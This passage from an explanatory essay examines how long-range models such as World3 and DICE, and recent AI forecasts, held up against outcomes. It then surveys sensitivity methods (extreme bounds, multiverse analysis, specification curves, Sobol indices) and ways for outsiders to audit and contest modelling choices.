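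Herrington's comparison is also a weaker test than it looks. The World3 team had recalibrated the model to data up to about 1990, and most of the scoring starts there, so a good fit to the level of each variable isn't surprising. Graham Turner earlier compared the original 1972 scenarios with up to 40 years of data and found that business as usual fitted best, so the best-fitting scenario depends on which version of World3 is tested.

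The data have settled one of the original choices. By about 1990 it was clear that fossil fuels were more plentiful than the 1972 standard run assumed, and Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote the book, argued that pollution would stop growth instead. Doubling the resources in World3 changes the cause of the collapse without preventing it, so the book's conclusion survived. Critics had shown that small changes to other parameters could change the model's path a good deal, but when Turner repeated their runs, the economy still overshot and collapsed. According to Craig and colleagues, the tendency to collapse disappeared when others modified the structure to allow for innovation and substitution. The dispute was therefore mostly about the model's structure. There has been plenty of innovation since 1972, but the two structures would give clearly different results only in later decades, which nobody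 has observed yet.

### What changed in DICE, and what didn't

Nordhaus later examined his own model, DICE, as he had examined World3. In *Evolution of modeling of the economics of global warming* (2018), he reran the 1992 version and compared it with the 2017 version. The 1992 version used data from the mid-1980s, so its figures for 2015 amount to 30-year forecasts.

| Quantity | 1992 version for 2015 | Actual 2015 | 1992 version for 2100 | 2017 version for 2100 |
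|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population (billions) | 6.9 | 7.4 | 9.8 | 11.1 |
| World output (trillions of 2010 dollars) | 78 | 105 | 219 | 816 |
| Industrial CO2 emissions (billions of tons) | 42 | 36 | 79 | 71 |
| CO2 in the air (parts per million) | 399 | 400 | 670 | 854 |

The forecast of carbon dioxide in the air for 2015 was almost perfect, but that was weak evidence that the forecasts for later years were right. Between the two versions of the model, Nordhaus replaced the equations for the carbon cycle, which determine how much of each year's emissions stays in the air. The change lowered the forecast for 2015 by 2 per cent and raised the forecast for 2100 by 34 per cent. Both sets of equations would have been close to the level measured in 2015.

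The forecast of world output was far off, but much of the error came from a change in definition. Nordhaus had switched from converting each country's output at market exchange rates to adjusting for what money buys locally, which makes poor countries look richer. The revision to the forecast for 2100 is more serious. Output per head grew by roughly 0.8 per cent a year after 2015 in the 1992 version, and by nearly 2 per cent in the 2017 version. The earlier figure reflected a common view in the 1980s that productivity growth would drop sharply after 2025. That figure could not be tested in 1992, and its replacement can't be tested either, because Nordhaus changed his mind before the date when growth was supposed to slow.

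His estimate of the 2015 social cost of carbon rose from about $5 a ton to $31. To find out why, he updated the 1992 version of his model one piece at a time.

| Revision | Effect on the social cost of carbon in 2015 |
|---|---|
| Carbon cycle | +66% |
| Damage function | +59% |
| Pure time preference and elasticity of marginal utility | +47% |
| Initial level of world output | +36% |
| Growth of productivity | +15% |
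| Everything else | +12% |

The six revisions multiply together to give a 6.8-fold increase, and new measurements explain only part of it. The third row is a pair of value judgements, which no data could have corrected. Data could hardly have corrected the damage function either. Nordhaus says that he "cobbled together" the first one from rudimentary information, and the estimated loss for three degrees of warming later rose from 1.3 to 2.1 per cent of output, although nobody had observed that much warming. The $31 is therefore a later estimate of something nobody has measured, not an observed outcome that could prove the $5 wrong.

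Nordhaus argues that errors of this size were to be expected. He divided each revision by the standard deviation from running the model many times with random parameters. Most of the ratios were below 1, and the largest, for temperature, was about 1.2. But he estimated those standard deviations in 2008 and later, with hindsight, and as he notes, the eventual errors may be larger because 2100 hasn't happened. In a separate comparison, he found that the range of different models' central estimates of warming by 2100 was 0.6 to 2.1 degrees wide, depending on the set of models, while random draws within DICE alone gave a range of 3.2 degrees. Models may agree because they share assumptions.

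Some errors came from people acting on warnings. The 1992 version greatly overestimated the warming from CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, because the Montreal Protocol had not yet proved effective at phasing them out. Craig and colleagues point out that a forecast can fail because people heeded it and prevented what it predicted, and a simple score would count that against it.

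### World population in 2100

Population forecasters have the best long-range record of the cases here. In 1958 the UN projected that there would be about 6.3 billion people in 2000, and there were about 6.1 billion. DICE's 30-year forecast was 7 per cent too low. Most of the people who will be alive in 30 years have already been born, and death rates usually change slowly, so even a poor guess about births causes only a limited error over that period.

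It does much more damage later. A population replaces itself when women have about 2.1 children each on average. If they have fewer, each generation is smaller than the last, roughly in the ratio of actual fertility to 2.1. About 130 million babies are born each year now. With 30-year generations, that number changes as follows.

| Long-run children per woman | Births a year after 30 years | Births a year after 60 years |
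|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 130 million | 130 million |
| 1.8 | 111 million | 96 million |
| 1.5 | 93 million | 66 million |

This is the main reason institutions disagree about 2100. In 2018 IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, projected about 9.5 billion people. In 2019 the UN projected 10.9 billion, with fertility at about 1.9 children per woman by the end of the century. In 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, projected 8.8 billion, with fertility at about 1.7. The UN's statistical model draws on the experience of countries where very low fertility partly recovered. The Seattle researchers tied fertility to women's schooling and access to contraception, both of which they expected to keep improving. Past data are consistent with either approach.

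The UN has since lowered its forecast, in 2022 to 10.4 billion and in 2024 to 10.2 billion. This brings it closer to rival forecasts, but it is still a forecast, and treating the latest estimate as the truth can mislead. In 2018 the 1992 figure of 9.8 billion looked like an error of 13 per cent beside the 11.1 billion in the 2017 version of DICE, but it is now closer to the UN's figure than the 11.1 billion is.

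These projections are evidence against a general rule that structure matters more than parameters. Rival demographers model births, deaths and ages in much the same way, and most of the gap between their projections comes from one long-run number. In Hudson and Jorgenson's case, though, good inputs did not make up for a bad structure. Nordhaus's review doesn't show which matters more, because he revised most of the components of DICE but kept its central structure throughout.

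### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Most of these tests took decades, but AI has provided some much quicker ones. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored predictions from about the previous 18 months. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030. His conclusion fits that earlier view, but he scored his own predictions as strictly as anyone else's.

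In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two had $100 billion by July. The worst miss was in mathematics, where the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026, and Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and not by much. What they expected within six months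 tended to take six to 18 months.

Todd traces his misses to two choices. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. Suppose a score rises from 2 to 4 per cent in six months. After another year and a half, it will be 10 per cent if it keeps gaining 2 points every six months, but 32 per cent if it keeps doubling. The town example involved the same choice between a straight line and constant growth, but there the sewers had to be built before anyone could check the forecast. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and did better afterwards.

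Forecasters did well over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. Forecasters were also close on most other tests. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they were 20 points too low. The choice of curve may have caused so little error because forecasting to the end of the same year mostly means extending a visible trend.

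Early data can test only near-term forecasts. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment. That result does little to show which of the economists' growth forecasts is right, because they differ mainly about later years. The AI 2027 scenario predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures of capability, but its revenue forecast was too low. It had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

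### The forecasts that people remember

The models in this record are a selected sample. Forecasters seldom look back at their own work, as Koomey, Craig and colleagues complain in *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling* (2003), and the reviews that do exist usually cover famous forecasts or models that survived. DICE could have a 25-year review only because Nordhaus kept it going that long. These cases are therefore a poor guide to how often long-range models fail, since they are mainly the ones that caused an argument.

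A survey from the early 1980s suggests how strong this selection might be. Martin Greenberger and colleagues asked nearly 200 energy experts to grade well-known studies from A to E for quality and for the attention they received. The survey team divided the experts into "traditionalists", who favoured growth and nuclear power, and "reformists", who favoured conservation and renewables. Craig and colleagues reproduce the grades. Both groups gave a joint study by the Ford Foundation and Resources for the Future an A for quality and a D for attention. Both gave Lovins an A for attention, but for quality the reformists gave him an A− and the traditionalists an E. His projected total for 2000 was one of the few that proved about right. The experts had graded the work long before the data arrived, largely according to what they already thought about nuclear power.

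One way to avoid this selection bias is to check projections that are published every year, whether or not anyone is interested in them. The US government publishes such projections in its *Annual Energy Outlook*. Sherwin, Henrion and Azevedo (2018), in a paper on how volatile and unpredictable American energy use and prices are, compared decades of them with what happened. They found that extreme errors had become more common in the most recent decade, so the forecasters' extra experience had not made the energy system easier to predict.

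## Does it help to try every reasonable combination of choices?

Checking a long-range model against the outcome takes decades, but a researcher can learn today how much its results depend on particular choices by changing those choices and running it again. Social scientists have done this more and more thoroughly since the early 1980s, and some now run thousands of versions of one analysis. This has exposed a number of fragile results, but it is less clear what to conclude when nearly all the versions agree.

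### Extreme bounds

Economists around 1980 often fitted hundreds or thousands of equations to the same data and published the few they liked best. Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, complained that hardly anyone took anyone else's results seriously any more. He thought a researcher's job was to show which assumptions lead to which conclusions.

Leamer's example was the question of whether executions deter murder. He used the murder rates of 44 American states in 1950 and a list of variables that might explain them. An equation with all the variables implied that each execution prevented about 13 murders, with a standard error of 7. Leamer then imagined five researchers who disagreed about which variables mattered. Each always included the variables he or she considered important, but could drop the doubtful ones or blend them in any proportions. For each researcher,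 Leamer calculated the lowest and highest estimates that this freedom allowed. Economists call the method extreme bounds analysis.

| Imaginary researcher | Variables always in the equation | Change in murders per execution |
|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Risk of conviction and execution, time served | −22.6 to −0.9 |
| Rational maximiser | The same, plus incomes and jobs | −15.9 to −10.2 |
| Eye-for-an-eye | Risk of execution | −28.7 to +1.9 |
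| Bleeding heart | Incomes and jobs | −25.6 to +12.4 |
| Crime of passion | Incomes, jobs and social conditions | −17.3 to +4.1 |

Leamer concluded that any inference about deterrence from these data was too fragile to believe. The first two researchers could reasonably object, because they find that executions prevent murders however they treat the variables they consider doubtful. The disagreement has shifted from the size of the effect to which variables are doubtful, and the same data can't resolve it.

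Other economists criticized the method itself. *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* showed that the bounds follow mathematically from a standard test for dropping variables, so they add no information, and argued that choosing the doubtful variables is as arbitrary as the selective reporting that Leamer wanted to end. The bounds also cover equations that nobody would defend. For example, the bleeding heart may control for twice the murder risk from one cause minus three times that from another. According to The Incidental Economist's *Leamer’s EconTalk Interview*, the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke later agreed with Leamer about the problem but not necessarily about the solution. They preferred better research designs, such as natural experiments. Those designs suit research on the death penalty, but nobody can design an experiment on the world economy of 2100.

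### A multiverse of 120 data sets

Leamer varied only the list of control variables. Steegen and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, looked at the decisions researchers make when they turn raw answers into a data set, before they fit any equation. They proposed running the analysis under every reasonable combination of these decisions and reporting all the results.

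They tried this on a published study of 275 women, which had found that on the fertile days of their cycle, single women were less religious and women in relationships were more religious. The p-value was 0.012, so chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about once in 80 studies. The original researchers had reached this result by making five decisions that they could easily have made differently.

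| Decision | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which days count as fertile | 5 | Days 7 to 14, or days 9 to 17 |
| How to predict the next period | 2 | From the length of the last cycle, or from the usual length |
| Who counts as single | 3 | Women who are dating count as single, as in a relationship, or not at all |
| Whether to drop women with irregular cycles | 3 | Keep everyone, or use one of two measures of cycle length |
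| Whether to drop women unsure of their dates | 2 | Keep them, or drop them |

Steegen and colleagues took most of the alternatives from earlier papers by the same research group, so that group would find it hard to call them unreasonable. The options give 180 combinations, but 60 are internally inconsistent, which leaves 120. Only seven of these gave a statistically significant result, and we would expect about six if fertility and religion were unrelated.

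The original researchers had repeated their study with 502 women and found the same pattern. The multiverse for this repeat study had 210 versions, of which 88 were significant. Most of the variation came from two decisions, one of which was who counts as single. Roughly one in seven versions was significant when women who were dating counted as being in a relationship, compared with more than half of the other versions.

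The exercise cast doubt on the finding and also exposed a badly worded survey question, which had offered "dating or involved with only one partner" as a single answer. Steegen and colleagues point out that a clearer question would have removed two-thirds of the versions. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see the data, would not have helped in the same way, because it commits them to one combination without showing what the others would have given. A modeller working on a question about 2100 can also use a multiverse to learn which choice matters most, but may have no equivalent of a clearer survey question to settle it.

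### The specification curve

A specification curve covers the choice of statistical model as well as the preparation of the data. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) lists the reasonable specifications, plots the estimates from lowest to highest, and tests the whole set at once. Its main example is a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. The journal that published this claim also published four critiques, each with a different specification that made the effect disappear.

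Simonsohn and colleagues found 1,728 reasonable specifications by varying choices such as which extreme storms to leave out and how to measure the femininity of a storm's name. In 1,704 of them, more feminine names were associated with more deaths, as originally claimed, but the association was statistically significant in only 37. They remarked that the journal could have published nearly 1,700 critical letters reporting no significant effect and 37 replies reporting one.

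To judge the set as a whole, they shuffled the names among the hurricanes at random, which destroys any real link between names and deaths, and ran all 1,728 specifications again. They repeated this 500 times. In 425 of the 500 shuffled data sets, at least 37 specifications were significant, so the real result was not unusual. Almost 99 per cent of the specifications pointed the same way in the real data, but this was also weak evidence of a real link, because about one shuffled data set in six was as lopsided. All the specifications use the same storms, so a chance pattern in the data pushes nearly all of them in the same direction.

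The method can also support a finding. In a field experiment with invented job applications, employers called back fewer applicants with distinctively Black names. The result was significant in 85 of 90 specifications, and hardly any shuffled datasets came close to that many.

Simonsohn and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disagreement that look alike. If researchers accept the same set of specifications but report different ones, a specification curve settles the matter. If they disagree about which specifications are valid, they need better theory rather than more analysis. The dispute over the immigration experiment is mostly of the second kind. The shuffling test also needs data in which the link of interest could be present or absent. A model of growth in 2060 has no such data, so running a thousand versions of it produces a specification curve but doesn't allow the shuffling test.

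### Two switches

Most modellers use a simpler check. They start from a preferred version and change one choice at a time, resetting each before changing the next. Suppose a model has two choices, each of which can be on or off. It gives 1 with both off, 3 with only one on, and 9 with both on. Starting with both off, the usual check never turns on both, so it reports a range of 1 to 3. Adding the two separate effects to the baseline gives 5, which is also far too low.

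The growth scenarios by Korinek and colleagues multiply three uncertain inputs. The modest scenario gives a productivity gain of 0.7 per cent. Moving one input at a time to its extreme value raises the gain to 1.8, 2.2 or 1.9 per cent, so a check that varied the inputs separately would give a range of 0.7 to 2.2 per cent. Moving all three inputs to their extreme values together gives a gain of 14.4 per cent.

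Changing one choice at a time misses a larger share of the combinations as the number of choices grows. With ten switches, it covers 11 of the 1,024 combinations. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about inputs that vary smoothly. The possible values of two inputs form a square, those of three form a cube, and those of ten form a ten-dimensional cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre never leaves the ball that just touches the cube's faces. In three dimensions the ball fills about half the cube, but in ten it fills about a quarter of one per cent, and the rest goes unexplored. The paper's review of highly cited papers found that many published analyses move only one input at a time.

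Modellers have understandable reasons to keep varying one assumption at a time. Any change in the output then has only one possible cause, and the model is less likely to crash near its usual settings. But Saltelli and colleagues also mention a worse reason, which is that an honest check may produce a range too wide for the client to use, such as a cost-benefit estimate that runs from a large loss to a large gain.

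The alternative is global sensitivity analysis, which changes all the inputs together and then works out how much of the variation in the output each one causes. The standard tool is a set of numbers that bear the name of the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For two inputs they satisfy

S₁ + S₂ + S₁₂ = 1

where S₁ is the share of the variance due to the first input alone, S₂ the share due to the second, and S₁₂ the share due to their interaction. To find S₁, average the output over everything else for each setting of the first input, then divide the variance of those averages by the total variance.

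If the four combinations of switches are equally likely, the outputs 1, 3, 3 and 9 have an average of 4 and a variance of 9. The average is 2 with the first switch off and 6 with it on, and the variance of those two averages is 4. The first switch's share of the total variance, S₁, is therefore 4/9. S₂ is also 4/9, and the remaining 1/9 comes from the interaction. Saltelli (2017, *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?*) recommends a total index, which adds up every share in which an input takes part. For each switch, the total is 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9.

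These shares depend on the modeller's beliefs as well as on the model. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that the first switch belongs on, and undecided about the second, would attribute 15 per cent of the variance to the first switch alone and 81 per cent to the second, even though the four outputs haven't changed. The 2 per cent that Tadepalli attributed to the elasticity of substitution therefore also depends on the modeller's beliefs, not only on facts about AI research.

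The interaction's share of the variance can also make a dangerous combination look harmless. Here the interaction accounts for only a ninth of the variance, yet it raises the worst case from 5 to 9. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) offers a more flexible measure, which compares versions that differ in a single decision and lets the analyst choose how to summarise the differences. Turning on the first switch adds 2 if the second is off and 6 if the second is on, so an analyst worried about extremes would report the 6.

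Interactions between modelling choices seem to matter in practice. *ForkSCOPE (2026)* reports that in the experiment where many teams studied immigration and welfare, the features that the organisers had identified in the analyses explained 2.6 per cent of the variation in results and left 95.2 per cent unexplained. Rewolinski and colleagues cite a later analysis using Sobol's method, which attributed most of the variation to interactions between decisions. No single decision looked important, because the effect of each depended on the others.

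### What does agreement prove?

If a modeller tries every reasonable combination of choices and the result barely changes, the best-known argument for trusting it comes from the ecologist Richard Levins, who wrote about models of evolving populations in 1966. Every such model simplifies, so he recommended treating a problem with several models that simplify in different ways but share a central biological assumption. If they all give the same answer, the answer probably doesn't come from the simplifications. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He used three models with different mathematics to argue that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wide range of conditions.

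The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober replied in 1993 that this works only if we know that one of the models is true. In that case, if all of them imply the result, the result is true. But if we know that they are all false, or don't know whether any is true, it is unclear why their agreement should count as evidence. The models may agree because of a shared feature that has nothing to do with the world.

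Their argument can be put in terms of probability. If there is a 30 per cent chance that at least one model in the set is right, and all of them imply the result, then the result has at least a 30 per cent chance of being true. Adding another model raises that minimum only if it makes the set more likely to include a correct one, so adding a hundred variations on a wrong idea does not raise it.

The philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni defended the practice in 2010 on more modest grounds. An economic model combines assumptions about how something works with others that make the equations solvable. By replacing assumptions of the second kind, economists can learn which of them, if any, a result depends on. The philosophers' example was the theory of why industry gathers in a few regions. Krugman's first model relied on convenient formulas for consumers' tastes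 and transport costs, and later models with different formulas still produced clusters. Evidence for the central mechanism therefore also supports the result, though the agreement between models adds no evidence about real factories.

The history of World3 supports this defence. The model still produced a collapse when Turner changed its parameters, but not when other modellers changed its structure. His runs agreed because they shared the structural assumption that led to collapse.

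### Models with the same ancestors

Levins's phrase applies only to independent models, and models in one field seldom are independent. Lucas, for example, took his equation for skills from Uzawa. Climate modelling teams add to code that earlier teams wrote. Burke and colleagues' equation appears in their own estimate of climate damage, in the level version by Newell and colleagues, and in one of the three models that Neal and colleagues extended.

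If 20 models each have a typical error of 10 points and their errors are independent, their average has a typical error of 2.2 points. If the errors of every pair of models have a correlation of 0.5, the average has a typical error of 7.2 points, slightly worse than the average of two independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot bring it below about 7.1.

Leamer illustrated this point by imagining a room full of volunteers measuring a coin's width with rulers. Their average measurement has some margin of error. Adding three more rooms of volunteers halves the calculated margin, but if the rulers are too crude, the true accuracy hardly improves and a micrometer is needed. He thought economists should put much more effort into finding different kinds of evidence, whose biases have different causes.

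Agreement can grow without new evidence. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 AI agents, each able to carry out a whole analysis by itself, the same stock-market data and the same six hypotheses. The agents disagreed much as human teams do, though they tried a narrower set of methods. They ran on two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and each version tended to use particular measures. For one hypothesis, about trading volume, whether agents measured volume in dollars or in shares explained 95 per cent of the differences. Written reviews by other AI systems barely changed the spread of estimates. After each agent saw the five top-rated reports, the estimates moved much closer together, largely because the agents imitated those reports. A reader who saw only the final estimates could mistake this imitation for a consensus.

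Economists who study energy and climate have a formal version of this practice, called a model comparison exercise, in which several teams run their own models on the same scenario. The Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University has organised them since the 1970s. These exercises are useful for showing where a disagreement comes from. When Kopits and colleagues used common inputs, for example, the highest of seven damage estimates was still more than eight times the lowest, so the disagreement lay mostly in the estimates themselves.

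Comparison exercises are much worse at measuring uncertainty. Saltelli considers it malpractice in climate research to treat a collection of related models as a random sample centred on the truth. Its spread reflects which models researchers happened to build. In Nordhaus's comparison, different models' central estimates of warming were closer together than those from random runs of DICE alone, which suggests that this spread can be too narrow.

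### Who decides what is reasonable?

All these methods start from a list of options that somebody has to write. Steegen and colleagues call their own list subjective, but they think showing only one combination is far more misleading. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, note the irony that picking the important combinations is yet another choice, and recommend fixing the list in advance. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis* (2025) suggests asking many researchers for options, because a single author can still quietly add or omit some.

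Gao and Xiao used AI agents to do this. One agent lists the options for a published paper, another rates their validity before anyone has seen a result, a third runs the valid combinations and a fourth checks the work. They tested ten papers from a management journal, at a cost of tens of dollars each. A comparable exercise with human teams in finance took 343 researchers and about 27 years of work. The direction of the published effects mostly held, but their statistical significance often did not. In eight of the ten papers, fewer than half of the valid specifications reproduced both the direction and the significance. The other two papers each had one result that held up in most specifications and one that held up in few.

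These figures depend heavily on what the system accepted as valid. In three papers, it rejected the authors' own main choice. In another, 77 per cent of the specifications had the published direction but none was significant, because the system required a particular significance test. That may well have been the right test, but a reader who disagrees would get a different percentage of significant results. The system makes it easy to run the combinations, but which of them should count is as open to dispute as before.

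Including too many options also causes problems. The psychologists Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad warned in 2021 that multiverses often treat options as interchangeable when they are not. Suppose a year of schooling raises pay by 8 per cent, and half of that increase comes from getting people into better occupations. An analysis that controls for occupation will find 4 per cent. Both figures are correct, but the first is the total effect of schooling and the second leaves out the part that comes through occupation. A multiverse that includes both will make the effect of schooling look fragile.

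A few poor options can affect most of the combinations in a multiverse analysis. If a researcher faces five decisions with three options each, and one option in each set is bad, 211 of the 243 combinations (87 per cent) contain at least one bad option. A critic could therefore discredit a finding by including a wide range of methods, some of them poor.

For this reason the share of specifications that support a finding is not the probability that the finding is true. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis (2026)* does not give such shares a direct probabilistic meaning. In the second study of fertility and religion, 42 per cent of the versions were significant, and dropping one of the three definitions of "single" raises this to about 55 per cent without any new data. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research (2025)* reran a study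 in 3,072 ways and matched all four of its results in only six. In about a third of the 3,072, however, at least one of the statistical models could not be fitted, and a researcher who met that problem would have tried something else.

Trying every combination covers only the options that researchers have thought of. Simonsohn and colleagues admit that a researcher can't think of every possibility in one sitting. Leamer called this the horizon problem. A farmer who wants to know whether fertiliser works may allow for sunlight, then rainfall, then temperature, then soil depth, and has no formal way to tell when to stop. A multiverse built on the first AI 2027 model could have tried every combination of doubling length and AI speed-up, but none of the versions would have included the shortage of chips for experiments that the forecasters added later.

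Leamer's only suggestion was to study the observations that don't fit. The AI 2027 forecasters did this when the speed-up at Anthropic surprised them, but they couldn't tell from it which part of their model was wrong.

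## How can people who did not build a model see its choices and contest them?

When a multiverse analysis misses an option, an outsider usually has to supply it. The outsider might be a rival economist, a court, or a resident who will have to pay for the sewers. Outsiders need to find out what the modeller chose and then need a way to get the choice changed. Researchers have worked much harder on the first problem than on the second.

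### Auditing the modelling as well as the model

Global sensitivity analysis shows which inputs move a model's output most, but it takes the model and its purpose as given. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, propose a wider check called sensitivity auditing, in which an auditor follows seven rules. Their title comes from Manzoni's novel *The Betrothed*, in which a young man protests that a priest is trying to confuse him with Latin. They think people sometimes use equations to confuse others in the same way.

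| Rule | What the auditor asks |
|---|---|
| Check for rhetorical use | Did somebody pick the answer first and build the model to reach it? |
| Hunt for assumptions | What does the calculation take for granted, including in numbers borrowed from other fields? |
| Detect "garbage in, garbage out" | Has anyone understated the doubt about the inputs to keep the output usable? |
| Find sensitive assumptions early | Which weak point will a critic find if the modeller doesn't? |
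| Aim for transparency | Could an outsider rerun the model and get the same result? |
| Do the right sums | Does the model answer the question that matters to the people affected? |
| Focus the analysis | Do the tests move all the assumptions together and follow the one output that the decision depends on? |

The nuclear waste store proposed for Yucca Mountain shows why the second rule matters. The safety model had 286 sub-models and assumed that water seeps through the rock at between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. Researchers then found, at the depth of the store, a form of chlorine that came from nuclear bomb tests, which implied that some water travelled about 3,000 millimetres a year. The model had treated the rock as uniform, although water runs quickly through cracks. Even a flawless sensitivity analysis would have tried only speeds from 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year, so somebody had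 to question the assumption of uniform rock to find the error.

Saltelli and colleagues also want a wider range of people to check models. They suggest focus groups, citizens' juries and interviews, in which organisers explain the model in layers, from simplest to most technical. In a later paper, Saltelli adds that an audit should examine the interests and power relationships behind a model.

The best worked case in the 2012 paper comes from the Netherlands, where the Health Council reported in 2000 a fairly consistent association between childhood leukaemia and living near overhead power lines. A ministry asked the national public health institute how many cases the lines would cause if the link were causal, and the institute calculated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, in a country with about 110 cases. De Jong and colleagues later went through the calculation with a group of experts, some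 of them from the institute, and found 35 assumptions, some of which the institute's report had not stated. The most influential was that power lines cause leukaemia at all, which the ministry had written into its question. The most doubtful assumptions came with figures borrowed from epidemiology, so an outsider who checked only the institute's own steps would have missed them.

Disclosure of this kind can change what users conclude. Laes and colleagues listed 30 calculation steps and assumptions behind an estimate of the cost of a large nuclear accident and showed them to people with a stake in the decision. Most rejected the model as a guide to policy because they found its assumptions implausible or contentious. This was only one exercise, though, and the participants still had no estimate of the cost.

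Saltelli also retells a contrasting story about the economist Kenneth Arrow, who worked on month-ahead forecasts as a weather officer during the Second World War. Statisticians in the unit found that the forecasts did no better than chance, and the forecasters asked to stop. They were told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them "for planning purposes".

### Scoring the support for a number

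De Jong's group judged each of the 35 assumptions with part of a system called NUSAP, which Silvio Funtowicz and Jerry Ravetz set out in 1990. The letters stand for five things to report about any number used in policy: its numeral, unit, spread (the margin of error), assessment (how reliable it is) and pedigree (how somebody arrived at it). Experts score pedigree on several criteria, each with a five-point scale, in a grid called the pedigree matrix.

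Suppose the modeller set the ceiling of 100,000 people in the town's S-curve by measuring the flat land on the map and multiplying it by the number of people per hectare in the town today. A reasonable scoring, on a scale from 0 to 4, would be the following.

| Criterion | What earns a 4 | What earns a 0 | Score for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | A direct measure of the quantity | A measure with little connection to it | 2: land stands in for people |
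| Empirical basis | A large sample of direct measurements | Crude speculation | 2: one map and one town |
| Method | Best available practice | No discernible rigour | 2: a sensible but rough multiplication |
| Validation | A comparison with independent measurements | None | 0: nobody has checked it |

The total is 6 out of 16, while last year's growth of 1,000 might get 14 because it comes from counting residents. Kloprogge and colleagues, whose procedure Saltelli and colleagues recommend, give priority to assumptions that have weak support and strongly affect the result. The ceiling has weak support, and removing it raises the forecast for year 75 from 95,300 to at least 125,000. The matrix can also guide further checks. For example, the validation score might rise from 0 to 3 if the same multiplication correctly predicts where growth stopped in the neighbouring valley.

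In the Dutch case, the assumptions that most influenced the estimated number of leukaemia cases had the weakest pedigrees, which a margin of error would not have shown.

The scores are also judgements. Economists who all like balanced growth will probably give a steady growth rate high marks for method. In a model of the year 2100, almost every assumption gets a low mark for validation, including the alternatives to the one being contested. In such cases the matrix is better at sorting assumptions within one model than at choosing between models.

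### Code that other people can run

An auditor can look for a model's assumptions much more easily in its code than in a description of the code. DeCarolis and colleagues looked through a decade of papers from the main international conference on energy modelling and found 43 models that project energy use and its costs. Of the 12 that appeared at least twice, only three, including DICE, had both code and data that anyone could download. DeCarolis helps to run one of the other two. The European Commission based its energy plan for 2050 partly on a closed model, and its advisory group asked for that model to be made public.

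Modellers who keep their code private want to protect their intellectual property, fear that novices will misuse the model, and don't want to spend time answering questions about it. Some are also uneasy about what a critic would find. But without the code, referees have to rely on the literature, their own intuition and the modeller's reputation. Programmers make roughly one to ten errors per thousand lines, so a model of 5,000 lines may contain five to fifty errors.

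In their 2012 survey, DeCarolis and colleagues ask for analysis that a third party can repeat, which means archiving the exact version of the code and the data behind each publication. Releasing the original model isn't enough. DICE was open, but none of the many researchers who had built named variants of it had published their modified code. One MIT model's licence requires users to publish any changes along with their results. Aldana, Barak Ventura and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Social Systems*, describe sharing code as common practice now.

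Repeating an analysis shows that the code does what its builder says, but not that the model is right. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) simulates households, firms and governments as AI takes over work, to find which taxes would reach the profits. He repeats each simulation with 10 to 12 sets of random numbers, and the program passes 142 automatic tests, some of which check that every payment has a recipient. Neither the repeated runs nor the tests could show that a real economy would behave like the simulated one. Criticism of an earlier version did more to change the model's features. Critics objected that no one in the model avoided its wealth tax and that its wealth gap came from an imposed formula rather than an economic mechanism. Wossnig rebuilt both parts and corrected an earlier, more dramatic result.

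People can also demand openness to cause delay. In 2006 the White House budget office proposed new standards for government risk assessments, which one critic, Robert Shull, saw as an attempt to bog regulation down "in the name of transparency". Each extra document takes an agency time to write, and a company that gains from delay can always ask for another. The former regulator David Michaels has described how industry exaggerated uncertainty to hold off a stricter limit on beryllium, a toxic metal. Saltelli and colleagues still favour transparency, but they warn auditors to look for exaggerated as well as hidden uncertainty.

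### What the sliders leave fixed

Few people will read thousands of lines of code, so some modellers put their model on a website and let visitors change it. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an ambitious example from the economics of AI, is an integrated assessment model in three parts. The first models how spending on chips and research produces computing power, the second how computing power automates tasks, and the third how automated tasks produce output, some of which pays for more chips.

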